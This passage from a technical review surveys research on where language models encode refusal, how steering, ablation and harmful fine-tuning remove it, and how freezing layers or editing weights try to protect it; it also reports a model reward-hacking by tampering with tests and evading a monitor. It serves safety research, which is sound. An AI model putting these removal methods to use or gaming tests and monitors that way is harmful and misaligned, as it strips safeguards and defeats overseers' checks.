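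Joad and colleagues then steered the models by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model ran. They tested 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. At lower strengths, the directions differed mainly in the strength needed to produce similar refusal rates. The crime direction at a strength of 30 made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones, while the humanizing direction needed a strength of 60 to reach 100% and 66%. This suggests that steering the two-domain assistant with a direction taken from cyber refusals would make it start refusing biology homework as well.

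Steering did change the stated reason for refusing. When steered with the humanizing direction, Gemma cited its own limits as a program in every examined refusal of a harmful request. With the crime direction, 88% of its refusals cited harm, law or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where safety was still the most common reason under the humanizing direction.

Removing directions gave less clear results. When the researchers removed a general safety direction from Gemma, refusals of crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics fell from 100% to zero, but refusals in the four non-safety categories fell only to 34–45%. This is consistent with a mechanism shared by refusals of all harms, with something else also contributing to the other refusals.

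Removing the hate-speech direction overturned less than 1% of Gemma's refusals in a mixed test, while removing the nearly identical crime direction overturned 14%. The choice of prompts seems to matter a lot. Removing one direction computed from a general safety dataset overturned 2% of refusals, while removing another, computed from a different sample of the same dataset, overturned 76%. So a small effect from removing one category's direction is weak evidence that the category has its own mechanism.

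Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gemma's dictionary had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. (The shared harmless prompts may inflate this count too.)

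The remaining features look more specialised, but a feature's apparent meaning depends on the prompts used to study it. One feature responded to requests about malware and doxxing among the crime prompts, and to requests to translate attached media among the prompts for unsupported tasks. A developer who found it using only cyber prompts might easily have mistaken it for a cyber detector.

### Refusing for different reasons

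The categories in that comparison differ in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* holds topic and wording nearly constant by using 213 sets of four prompts, which cover 20 topics, including cybersecurity abuse. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something that would be unsafe or invade someone's privacy. The model should decline both. The other two prompts are controls, edited slightly to make them answerable.

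The researchers subtracted the average activations of the controls from those of the matching refusals, which gave a knowledge direction and a safety direction. In six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, a quarter to halfway through the network.

They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, and call this shared part dominant. That figure is not separate evidence. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$, the component along the midway line is always

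$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

so a cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92. Two directions at right angles would still give 0.71.

In the transfer tests, a classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts. One trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Safety refusal therefore seems to rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusal seems to involve something of its own.

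The knowledge-specific part becomes pronounced only in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favours tokens such as "sorry" over "yes" and "sure", while the contrast between the two directions separates words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently". The researchers' interpretation is that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so this account may not hold for borderline requests.

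Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a clearer separation in Gemma-2-9B. They compared refusals of requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons, with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. Switching off 250 features aligned with the harmful-content direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off 250 features aligned with the self-reference direction cut refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

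Of the activation studies, this one comes closest to weakening one kind of refusal while sparing another. But most of the lost self-reference refusals became evasive answers, and the average change in compliance was small enough to be due to chance. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction with 10 prompts per category, and they note that with so few prompts in 3,584 dimensions, any linear classifier separates the categories perfectly. They therefore rely on the interventions for evidence, but the removal tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

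They also added the harmful-content direction to questions about the model that it already refused. The model mostly kept refusing, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

### One mechanism or one per domain?

These studies sort refusals by reason or by type of harm. Tucker and Leon (2026) sorted them by subject in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*. They extracted and compared refusal directions in distinct knowledge domains, and concluded that the direction is universal and that removing it therefore weakens safeguards in every domain.

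That fits the close similarity among the harm categories. Overall, the evidence favours one shared mechanism for refusing harmful requests. Refusals for other reasons seem to use part of this mechanism and add something to it. Nothing here suggests that a model trained in the usual way has separate refusal mechanisms for biology and cybersecurity.

Refusal rates can differ between domains even if the mechanism is shared. Llama-3-8B, for example, refuses chemical requests more often than cyber ones, which may be because requests in different domains activate the mechanism to different degrees. A shared mechanism also means that the refusal direction alone can't be used to identify a request's subject, which is why methods that switch refusal on by topic add a separate test for the topic.

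Training might make the refusal directions for different categories separable. Khindkar and Povarova cite Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who obtained separable directions after fine-tuning a model with category refusal tokens. A developer who wants separate controls for each category may therefore have to train them into the model.

### Looking for a safety region in the weights

Several groups claim to have found a safety region, a set of weights, neurons or layers that carries a model's safety behaviour. Such a region would be useful to developers, who could, for example, freeze it during later training. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real safety region should pass three tests. Changing it should change how the model handles harmful requests, changing it should leave other abilities alone, and different safety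 datasets should lead to the same region. Earlier work had checked the first two to some extent, so they checked the last one for four methods:

- SNIP and Wanda are two scores for individual weights. SNIP estimates how much a weight affects the loss on refusals of harmful prompts, and Wanda how much it affects the output. The region is the top few percent of weights in each weight matrix.
- SafeNeuron works with neurons, meaning whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. It measures how much the model's internal activations change without each neuron, and keeps the neurons that rank high on every harmful prompt.
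- NLSR trains a LoRA adapter for safety, exaggerates its effect, compresses it, and keeps the largest 20% of the adapter's weights.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers. It first finds where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge, then scales the weights of candidate layers up or down and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses.

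Li and colleagues ran each scoring method on ten datasets and measured the agreement between the resulting regions by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_n|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of several regions is the number of weights that are in all of them divided by the number that are in at least one. Suppose one dataset gives a region of weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives 3, 4, 5 and 6. The regions share two weights out of six, so the IoU is 0.33. If a third dataset gives 4, 5, 6 and 7, only weight 4 is in all three regions, and the IoU falls to 1/7, or 0.14.

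They then repeated the measurement after removing every weight that the same method also linked to ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Method | Unit | IoU across ten datasets | IoU without weights shared with ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Adapter weights | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
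| NLSR, Mistral-7B | Adapter weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An IoU across ten sets is a strict measure, and it can make substantial overlap look small. Suppose ten regions contain 100 weights each, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that region. Any two regions share 80% of their weights, but the IoU is 80 divided by 280, or 0.29. For ten regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.29 means that the weights common to all of them make up between 31% and 80% of each region. If each dataset picked out 1% of the weights at random, the IoU would be practically zero. So some weights recur across datasets far more than chance would predict, but the region's boundaries change from one dataset to another.

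The drop in the last column is harder to dismiss. Much of the overlap between datasets is also important for ordinary instructions, which makes sense because a model has to interpret a request before it can judge it. If a developer edits or freezes only the purely safety-related remainder, the parts affected will depend heavily on the dataset.

Even the moderate overlaps may overstate how well each method's results agree across datasets, because nine of the ten datasets came from a single source. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the IoU (without the ordinary-ability weights) fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was from that source, but by 23.7% when it was the method's original dataset, which came from elsewhere.

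Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first stage of SafeLayer. In all four models they tried, activations for harmful and harmless prompts began to diverge in roughly the same middle layers whichever dataset they used. The second stage is meant to locate the exact boundaries, but its original evaluation code wasn't available, and their replacement didn't reproduce the published refusal counts. The upper boundary also varied with the test prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the peaks that should mark it fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

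### Regions found from one kind of harm

The experiment most relevant to domains used datasets that each covered one kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, Li and colleagues took 128 examples from each of five categories: cybercrime, drugs, endangering national security, human trafficking and violence. For SafeNeuron, they took 200 examples from each of 12 categories, including cybercrime, drugs, privacy violations, copyright and white-collar crime. They left out NLSR because they couldn't find enough data.

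If safety weights depended on the domain, categories with similar subject matter should lead to similar regions. The researchers therefore measured how similar each pair of categories' prompts were in meaning and how much their regions overlapped after removal of the ordinary-ability weights. Overlap varied more between pairs than it had with the mixed datasets. The correlation between prompt similarity and overlap was 0.75 to 0.77 for Wanda. For SNIP it was 0.68 on Llama-2-13B and about 0.5 on Llama-2-7B, where it was not statistically significant. SafeNeuron's correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

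At the level of single weights, the refusal region does seem to depend on the subject, and similar subjects share more of it. The correlation of 0.77 accounts for about 59% of the variation in overlap. At the level of neurons, the correlation is 0.28, which accounts for only about 8%. The results for single weights are based on just ten pairs of categories, and the pairs aren't independent because each category appears in four of them.

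The link could also reflect knowledge of a topic rather than refusal. Li and colleagues subtracted from each region the weights important for general instructions, but those instructions probably don't draw much on knowledge of drugs, for example. The weights left in the drug region could therefore be for understanding drug questions, not refusing them. Subtracting the weights important for harmless drug questions as well would test this, serving the same purpose as look-alike prompts in refusal training. The study also compared regions without changing them, so it doesn't show whether editing the cybercrime region would leave refusals about violence intact.

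### Transplanting refusal between models

Another approach is to copy selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without that training and see whether the second model starts to refuse. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models, using the same architecture within each pair. They tested only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so copying no weights would produce no refusals and copying all of them would make the counterpart refuse every prompt.

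For the pair based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, they ran a larger test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

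The MLP weights clearly matter more than attention, and the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, agreed. But the same weights also carried over much of the over-refusal. (The 33 refusals are not an ordinary over-refusal rate, since the researchers had chosen harmless prompts that the trained model refused.)

To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. They ran this search for both pairs on three sets of 30 prompts. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, and they base their claim that refusal concentrates there on this result.

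The concentration is mild, though. In two of the six searches, that block only tied on refusals and won on a secondary criterion. In the larger test, it restored 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next-best block and 61 for all the MLP weights, so a seventh of the MLP layers accounted for about a fifth of their effect. In the Llama pair, it restored at most 2 of 30 refusals by itself. In the table, the second half of the DeepSeek model, which doesn't contain layers 8 to 11, also restored more refusals than the first half.

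The blocks also interact. In the larger test, six of the seven blocks together restored 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced that to 61. In one of the small tests, layer 8 alone restored 5 refusals and layer 10 alone restored 1, but together they restored none. Some of this is surely noise, given 30 prompts per set. But if the blocks' effects don't add up, a developer can't find the best combination by scoring each block separately.

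### How both results can be true

An unstable safety region is compatible with a favoured block of layers because the two findings describe the network at very different scales. Four layers of these models contain hundreds of millions of MLP weights. The weights identified using two datasets could therefore have no overlap, giving an IoU of zero, and still all lie within layers 8 to 11.

SNIP and Wanda also can't detect whether refusal is concentrated at a particular depth. They take the same percentage of weights from every matrix, so each layer contributes that percentage whether or not it matters more than the others. SafeLayer does compare depths, and its reproducible first stage also points to the middle of the network.

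The transplant results also depend on the dataset. After layers 8 to 11, the second block chosen for the DeepSeek pair was layers 16 to 19 on one prompt set and layers 20 to 23 on the other two. For the Llama pair, the second block was different on each of the three sets. The rough location is therefore more stable than the details, roughly as one would expect if many weights each contribute a little to refusal and each dataset involves a somewhat different subset of them.

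Neither study identifies a region for biology or for cyber. The transplants mixed all kinds of harm, and Li and colleagues' categories included cybercrime but not biology. To find such a region, the developer of the two-domain assistant would need harmful and harmless prompts in both domains. The developer would then need to change the candidate biology weights and check that refusals of dangerous biology requests changed, while refusals of offensive cyber requests and answers to the harmless questions did not.

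## Limiting the weight update to chosen layers or modules

A developer who has found the part of a network that probably handles refusal can try to confine safety training to that part and leave the other weights unchanged. The developer can also try to protect that part when someone later fine-tunes the finished model, for example when a hospital adapts the two-domain assistant to its own records. Confining the training to a small part of the network works fairly well, but protecting that part has so far held up only against small amounts of harmful data. Success at the first therefore doesn't show that the second will work, though people often take it as evidence that it will.

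### Training only selected neurons

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained only the feed-forward neurons that respond to harmful prompts. They recorded each neuron's strongest response to each prompt and fitted a linear classifier in every layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They classed neurons with unusually large positive classifier weights as safety neurons, then grouped those that respond to similar prompts and gave each group one shared update, leaving about 0.4 million parameters to train per model. On text models, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, close to the result of full fine-tuning.

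That result alone doesn't show that the choice of neurons mattered. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, compared chosen neurons with random ones. They started with models that had little or no safety training and looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the other neurons in the feed-forward layers. To find one, they searched for a selection of neurons that refuses harmful requests when the rest are off, while the rest comply when the selection is off. The circuits held less than 1% of the parameters. The researchers then ran safety training with a LoRA adapter that could change only the circuit:

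$$W' = W + MBA$$

$M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron. If a layer had four neurons and only the second belonged to the circuit, only the second row of $W$ would change.

The table shows results after SFT. Each cell gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. SN-Tune is an older method that trains safety neurons identified in a different way.

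| What training could change | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 17.0% / 18.8% | 0.6% / 28.4% | 0.6% / 7.6% |
| SN-Tune neurons | 0.0% / 86.4% | 4.4% / 42.0% | 5.0% / 25.6% |
| Random neurons, as many as in the circuit | 18.9% / 2.8% | 20.8% / 5.6% | 9.4% / 5.2% |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% / 1.6% | 6.9% / 6.8% | 2.5% / 5.6% |

On harmless prompts, updating random neurons worked about as well as updating the circuit, so most of the drop in over-refusal seems to come from changing few neurons, whichever they are. The choice of neurons mattered for harmful prompts, where updating the circuit gave an average attack success rate 7 to 15 percentage points lower than updating random neurons, over four training runs per model.

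The circuit-trained Llama model's over-refusal is low partly because the model refuses less in general. It still complied with 62.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 50.5% after ordinary LoRA and 64.5% before either kind of training.

The circuit is also not unique. Independent searches in the same model found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons on average, although each could produce refusals without the others. This fits the low overlap that Li and colleagues found between safety regions. A developer who wants to train refusal into part of a model therefore has many places to choose from, but it is harder to protect refusal by guarding one place.

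Choosing whole layers is a coarser option. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that, in a 26-layer model, safety training worked better on a single middle-to-deep layer than on a single shallow one. Updating four layers spread across the network gave 96.8% safe answers, compared with 92.4% for updating all 26.

None of these methods limits refusal to a subject. As with a rank-1 adapter, that still depends on the training data.

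### Keeping refusal in a removable adapter

A developer can also leave every original weight unchanged and keep the safety training in a separate LoRA adapter. *CLEAR* (2026) computes each adapted layer's output as

$$Wh + g\,\Delta W h$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $\Delta W$ is the safety adapter and $g$ sets its strength for the current prompt. The adapter's training data contains only unsafe prompts paired with safe replies. It needs no harmless examples because $g$ should be close to zero on harmless prompts. *SafeRI* (2026), a similar method for models that also take images, uses a $g$ of either 0 or 1 for each token. While $g$ is 0, the model behaves exactly like the original.

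The guarantee for harmless prompts is therefore limited by the accuracy of the detector that sets $g$. The adapter is also easy to remove, which helps a developer who wants to update it but lets anyone else who has the weights remove the protection.

### Steering what each example can change

During training, the optimiser uses the gradient from each example to change the model's weights. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these changes depending on what the example contains, so that the model learns certain things only in a chosen part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. Later researchers have mostly used it to collect dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour in weights that they can then delete. An assistant built this way lacks the knowledge to answer a question about dangerous biology well, but it doesn't refuse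 the question.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For articles clearly about something else, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to do without them. Training on articles with uncertain labels could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

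With masking, biology articles that are missed during labeling seem to change mainly the reserved weights. If biology articles are instead deleted from the training data, any that are missed train the whole model. At the same level of general ability, the masked model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data, though training on general topics was about 6% slower. The removal was also hard to undo. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, about as many as the filtered models (85 and 92 million). A model that had unlearned biology after ordinary training needed only 13 million.

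Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each domain a removable module of its own. Each feed-forward layer computes

$$h_{out} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{in})$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, which is always on, every other $E_i$ is a small module for one domain, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. They trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off gave roughly the model they would have got by leaving out that domain's data, and this pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion weights. One training run replaced five.

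Leaving out a domain's data doesn't remove all of a model's ability in that domain, though. In a small test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module switched off predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. For a model trained with that topic's stories filtered out, the figure was 65%, so the remaining ability probably comes from what the topics have in common. The virology module also learns from general virology papers, so switching it off would probably worsen the two-domain assistant's answers about vaccines too.

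Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. In these models, each feed-forward layer consists of many blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They copied the experts that hazardous text used much more than general text did, then continued training so that hazardous text changed only the copies and the router, while general text ran without the copies. They then deleted the copies and cleaned up what was left with a light round of unlearning.

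On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, the Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% before this treatment and 32.4% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the score to 42.8%. With the best standard unlearning method, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%, undoing nearly all of the unlearning.

These experiments move knowledge, but refusal is a behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient routing can work for behaviours too. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. A monitor detected only one kind of cheating, and when the researchers penalised what it detected, the model switched to another kind and cheated in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, flagged attempts changed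 only a temporary adapter. After the researchers deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

A developer could try to route refusal training the same way, so that dangerous biology examples change only a biology adapter and offensive cyber examples change only a cyber adapter. None of these studies tried this, and the developer would still have to check whether the biology adapter also makes the model refuse cyber requests.

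### Who can protect refusal from later training

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new data is harmless, and a few dozen harmful examples can remove it. The original developer's options depend on who runs the training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service decides which weights its customers may change, but one that publishes its weights has no such control and would need a model that resists training. Rosati, in *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, describes a research goal of finding weights that are impossible, slow or expensive to train for a chosen domain, such as weapons development. Specifying the domain and guaranteeing the resistance are still open problems.

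The simplest option for a fine-tuning service is to freeze some layers, leaving their weights unchanged while the customer's data trains the others. SafeLayer identifies certain middle layers and freezes them, which largely preserved refusal in tests. Those tests fine-tuned models on ordinary data or data containing a hidden trigger, but not directly on harmful requests with harmful answers.

### Freezing the layers where refusal recovers

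Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*) ran that harder test on six open chat models from four families. They fine-tuned each model on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then measured refusal on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

After 100 examples, the models refused almost nothing. They could still tell the requests apart, however. A linear classifier trained on the original model's activations mostly still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the damaged model. (Versions of the models without any safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so this ability comes mainly from pretraining.)

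To find where refusal had broken down, the researchers ran the original and damaged models on the same text and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, repeating this for every new token. In Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers, numbered from 0), replacement at layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, while replacement at layer 15 restored it to 77–91%. They define the recovery depth $\ell^*$ as the shallowest measured layer at which replacement restores at least half as much refusal as it does at the last layer.

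Because the layers up to $\ell^*$ seemed to be the ones to protect, Lee and colleagues froze them all and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples, training only the layers above. For Llama, they froze layers 0 to 17, slightly more than necessary. The ranges in the table cover three training runs. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated the replies as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, nothing frozen | Refusal after, layers frozen | Unsafe replies, nothing frozen | Unsafe replies, layers frozen |
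|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

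Freezing did not preserve refusal in any of the six models, but it made the replies less harmful, especially in the OLMo models. The share of replies that Llama Guard rated safe even though they matched no standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%, and most of these replies mentioned that the request was illegal or unethical. A developer who counts only standard refusal phrases would miss this benefit. Even with freezing, most replies were unsafe in five of the models.

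The result doesn't depend on LoRA or on this choice of layers. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen left refusal at 0–1%. Fine-tuning with the published SafeLayer layers frozen also lowered refusal, from more than 92% to 0–19%, in the four models for which those layers were available.

They then looked for the new damage by measuring the recovery depth again in Llama with different numbers of layers frozen.

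| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30 or deeper in all three |

The damage stayed at or near layer 15 as long as fine-tuning could still change that layer. Once the frozen block covered it, the damage moved up more than ten layers. Freezing reduced the total size of the weight changes to 55% of what it was without freezing, but the change in each matrix that could still be trained was 57% larger. In the other models, the recovery depth ended two to nine layers above the frozen block. This is weaker evidence of relocation because the depth had mostly been close to the boundary already.

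Freezing all but the last one or two layers helped preserve refusal in only some models. Refusal still fell to 13% or less in four models, but it stayed at 33% to 96% in the two OLMo models.

### What freezing still protects against

A fine-tuning service also has well-meaning customers whose data includes a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested this case on Llama with 100 training examples for an ordinary task, replacing some with harmful ones.

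| Harmful share of the data | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

At 5%, freezing preserved most refusals, and the model learned the customer's task nearly as well as it did without freezing. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network left refusal at only 2–6%, so the choice of layers matters here. This is the best counterevidence to the negative result. A provider that freezes these layers protects customers who accidentally include a little harmful data, with little loss in task performance, but a customer who wants to remove refusal can still do so by supplying more harmful data.

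The 5% figure may not carry over to larger datasets. All the mixtures had 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones. In the tests with only harmful data, freezing also preserved refusal at five and ten examples but had failed by 25, which suggests that the number of harmful examples matters at least as much as their share. A customer with 10,000 examples could have 500 harmful ones at the same 5%, which the study did not test. The limit also varies between models. At 25 harmful examples, freezing kept refusal at 95–98% in OLMo-2-7B but at only 21–52% in Tulu.

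### Why a place that can be found may be impossible to defend

In a toy model, the recovery test can correctly identify the damaged layers and the defence can still fail. Suppose each part of the network adds to a refusal score in the residual stream, and the model refuses if the total is above 5. In the original model, the early layers add 8 and the late layers add 1, totalling 9. Harmful fine-tuning cuts the early contribution to 1, so the total falls to 2 and the model complies. Putting back the original early activations restores the total to 9, which correctly shows that this fine-tuning damaged the early layers.

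If the developer now freezes the early layers at 8, fine-tuning can instead teach the late layers to add −6, which brings the total back to 2. The recovery test found only what one attack had damaged, but a defence needs to cover everything any attack could damage. That is a much larger part of the network when later layers can cancel what earlier ones added.

When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back to the damaged Llama model, refusal returned to 37% at best, so a single score doesn't measure everything that was lost. They also cite research on editing facts in language models, which similarly found that the layer where tracing locates a fact isn't the best layer to edit.

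One response is to spread refusal across more neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly finds the neurons that dominate refusal and suppresses them during safety training, so that other neurons learn to produce refusals. The aim is to leave no small set of neurons whose loss would remove refusal, which is the opposite of confining it to chosen parts of the model.

### Correcting the update afterwards

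A provider can also let the customer train freely and then correct the weight change. Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, assumes that the difference between a safety-trained model and its untrained base shows which directions in weight space are safe. With $V$ for that difference in one weight matrix and $\sigma$ for its largest singular value (a measure of its size), the version that Lee and colleagues tested replaces the customer's update $\Delta W$ with

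$$\Delta W' = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\sigma^2}\,\Delta W$$

which keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along the safe directions. If the only safe direction were the first axis, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). *CSULoRA* (2026) uses the same kind of difference but shrinks the part of the update that overlaps with it, on the view that this is where fine-tuning can disturb safety. It lists as a limitation that the estimated directions may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other things the model learned.

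Lee and colleagues compared projection with shrinking the whole update to the same size. Against two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning on Llama, projection restored refusal to 80–96%, while shrinking restored it to 28–78%. Against two kinds designed to get around a weight repair, both methods restored it to more than 90%. The safe directions therefore helped in the ordinary cases, but in the other two the benefit came from removing most of the update. Projection left only 8–17% of the update's size, so a customer would probably lose much of the task training too.

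Removing just the two largest components of the update restored refusal to 76–100% in four models after short fine-tuning of the attention weights. On Llama, longer training on more of the weights reduced the recovery to about a third of the original refusal rate, and fine-tuning designed to defeat this repair reduced it to zero.

### Restoring refusal after domain fine-tuning

Most companies that fine-tune a model want a medical or legal assistant and have no interest in removing refusal. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair such models by editing the weights directly. They take the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and change a weight matrix $W$ in the fine-tuned model to

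$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the layer's output used to be $h$, it is now

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r$$

The edit therefore adds more of the refusal direction when the output looks more like the output for a harmful prompt. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it adds 2 for a prompt where $r^{\top}\Pi h$ is 4, and 0.1 for one where it is 0.2.

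The researchers tested five public models that others had fine-tuned for a domain. In-domain requests are harmful requests about the model's field. GCG is an automated jailbreak method.

| Model | In-domain requests answered, before and after | GCG success, before and after | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 points |
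| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 points |

The repair worked very well on Gemma-2 and unevenly on Llama-2. The finance test has 142 prompts, and the Llama-2 finance model improved by two of them. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. They measured false refusals on general instructions, but harmless medical questions that sound dangerous would have been a harder test.

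The edit used no safety data from any of the domains. It strengthens a general refusal direction, so it is confined to a few weight matrices but not to a subject. In the medical Llama-2 model, fine-tuning had reduced the repaired layer's output along the refusal direction by about a quarter, but almost all of that loss came from earlier layers rather than from changes to the layer's own weights.

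In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) repair LoRA adapters that users download from others. They used base models with no refusal training, so any refusals had to come from the adapter. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time on average with ordinary domain adapters, compared with 1.4% for adapters also trained on safety data. They then trained a network on pairs of these adapters to translate unsafe adapter weights into safer ones. Across eight domains, the network cut the attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the domain knowledge.

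They also found that the corrections for different domains point in almost unrelated directions. This is weak evidence that medicine and law have separate refusal mechanisms, because unrelated vectors are nearly always close to right angles in spaces with this many dimensions, and Yu and colleagues' circuits show that quite different sets of weights can produce the same refusals. Chhabra and colleagues' edit uses one general direction and still clearly helped in four of the five domain models.

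If the provider can do some retraining, Behrouzi and colleagues' safety neurons are another option. They reused the groups of neurons found in the original models to retrain ten fine-tuned versions, and the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. But they assume that attackers can only send prompts, so their results don't show that the repair would last through another round of fine-tuning.

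### Five checks before relying on a location

Lee and colleagues use their failures to derive five checks for any defence based on a location in the network. A practitioner can use them as follows.

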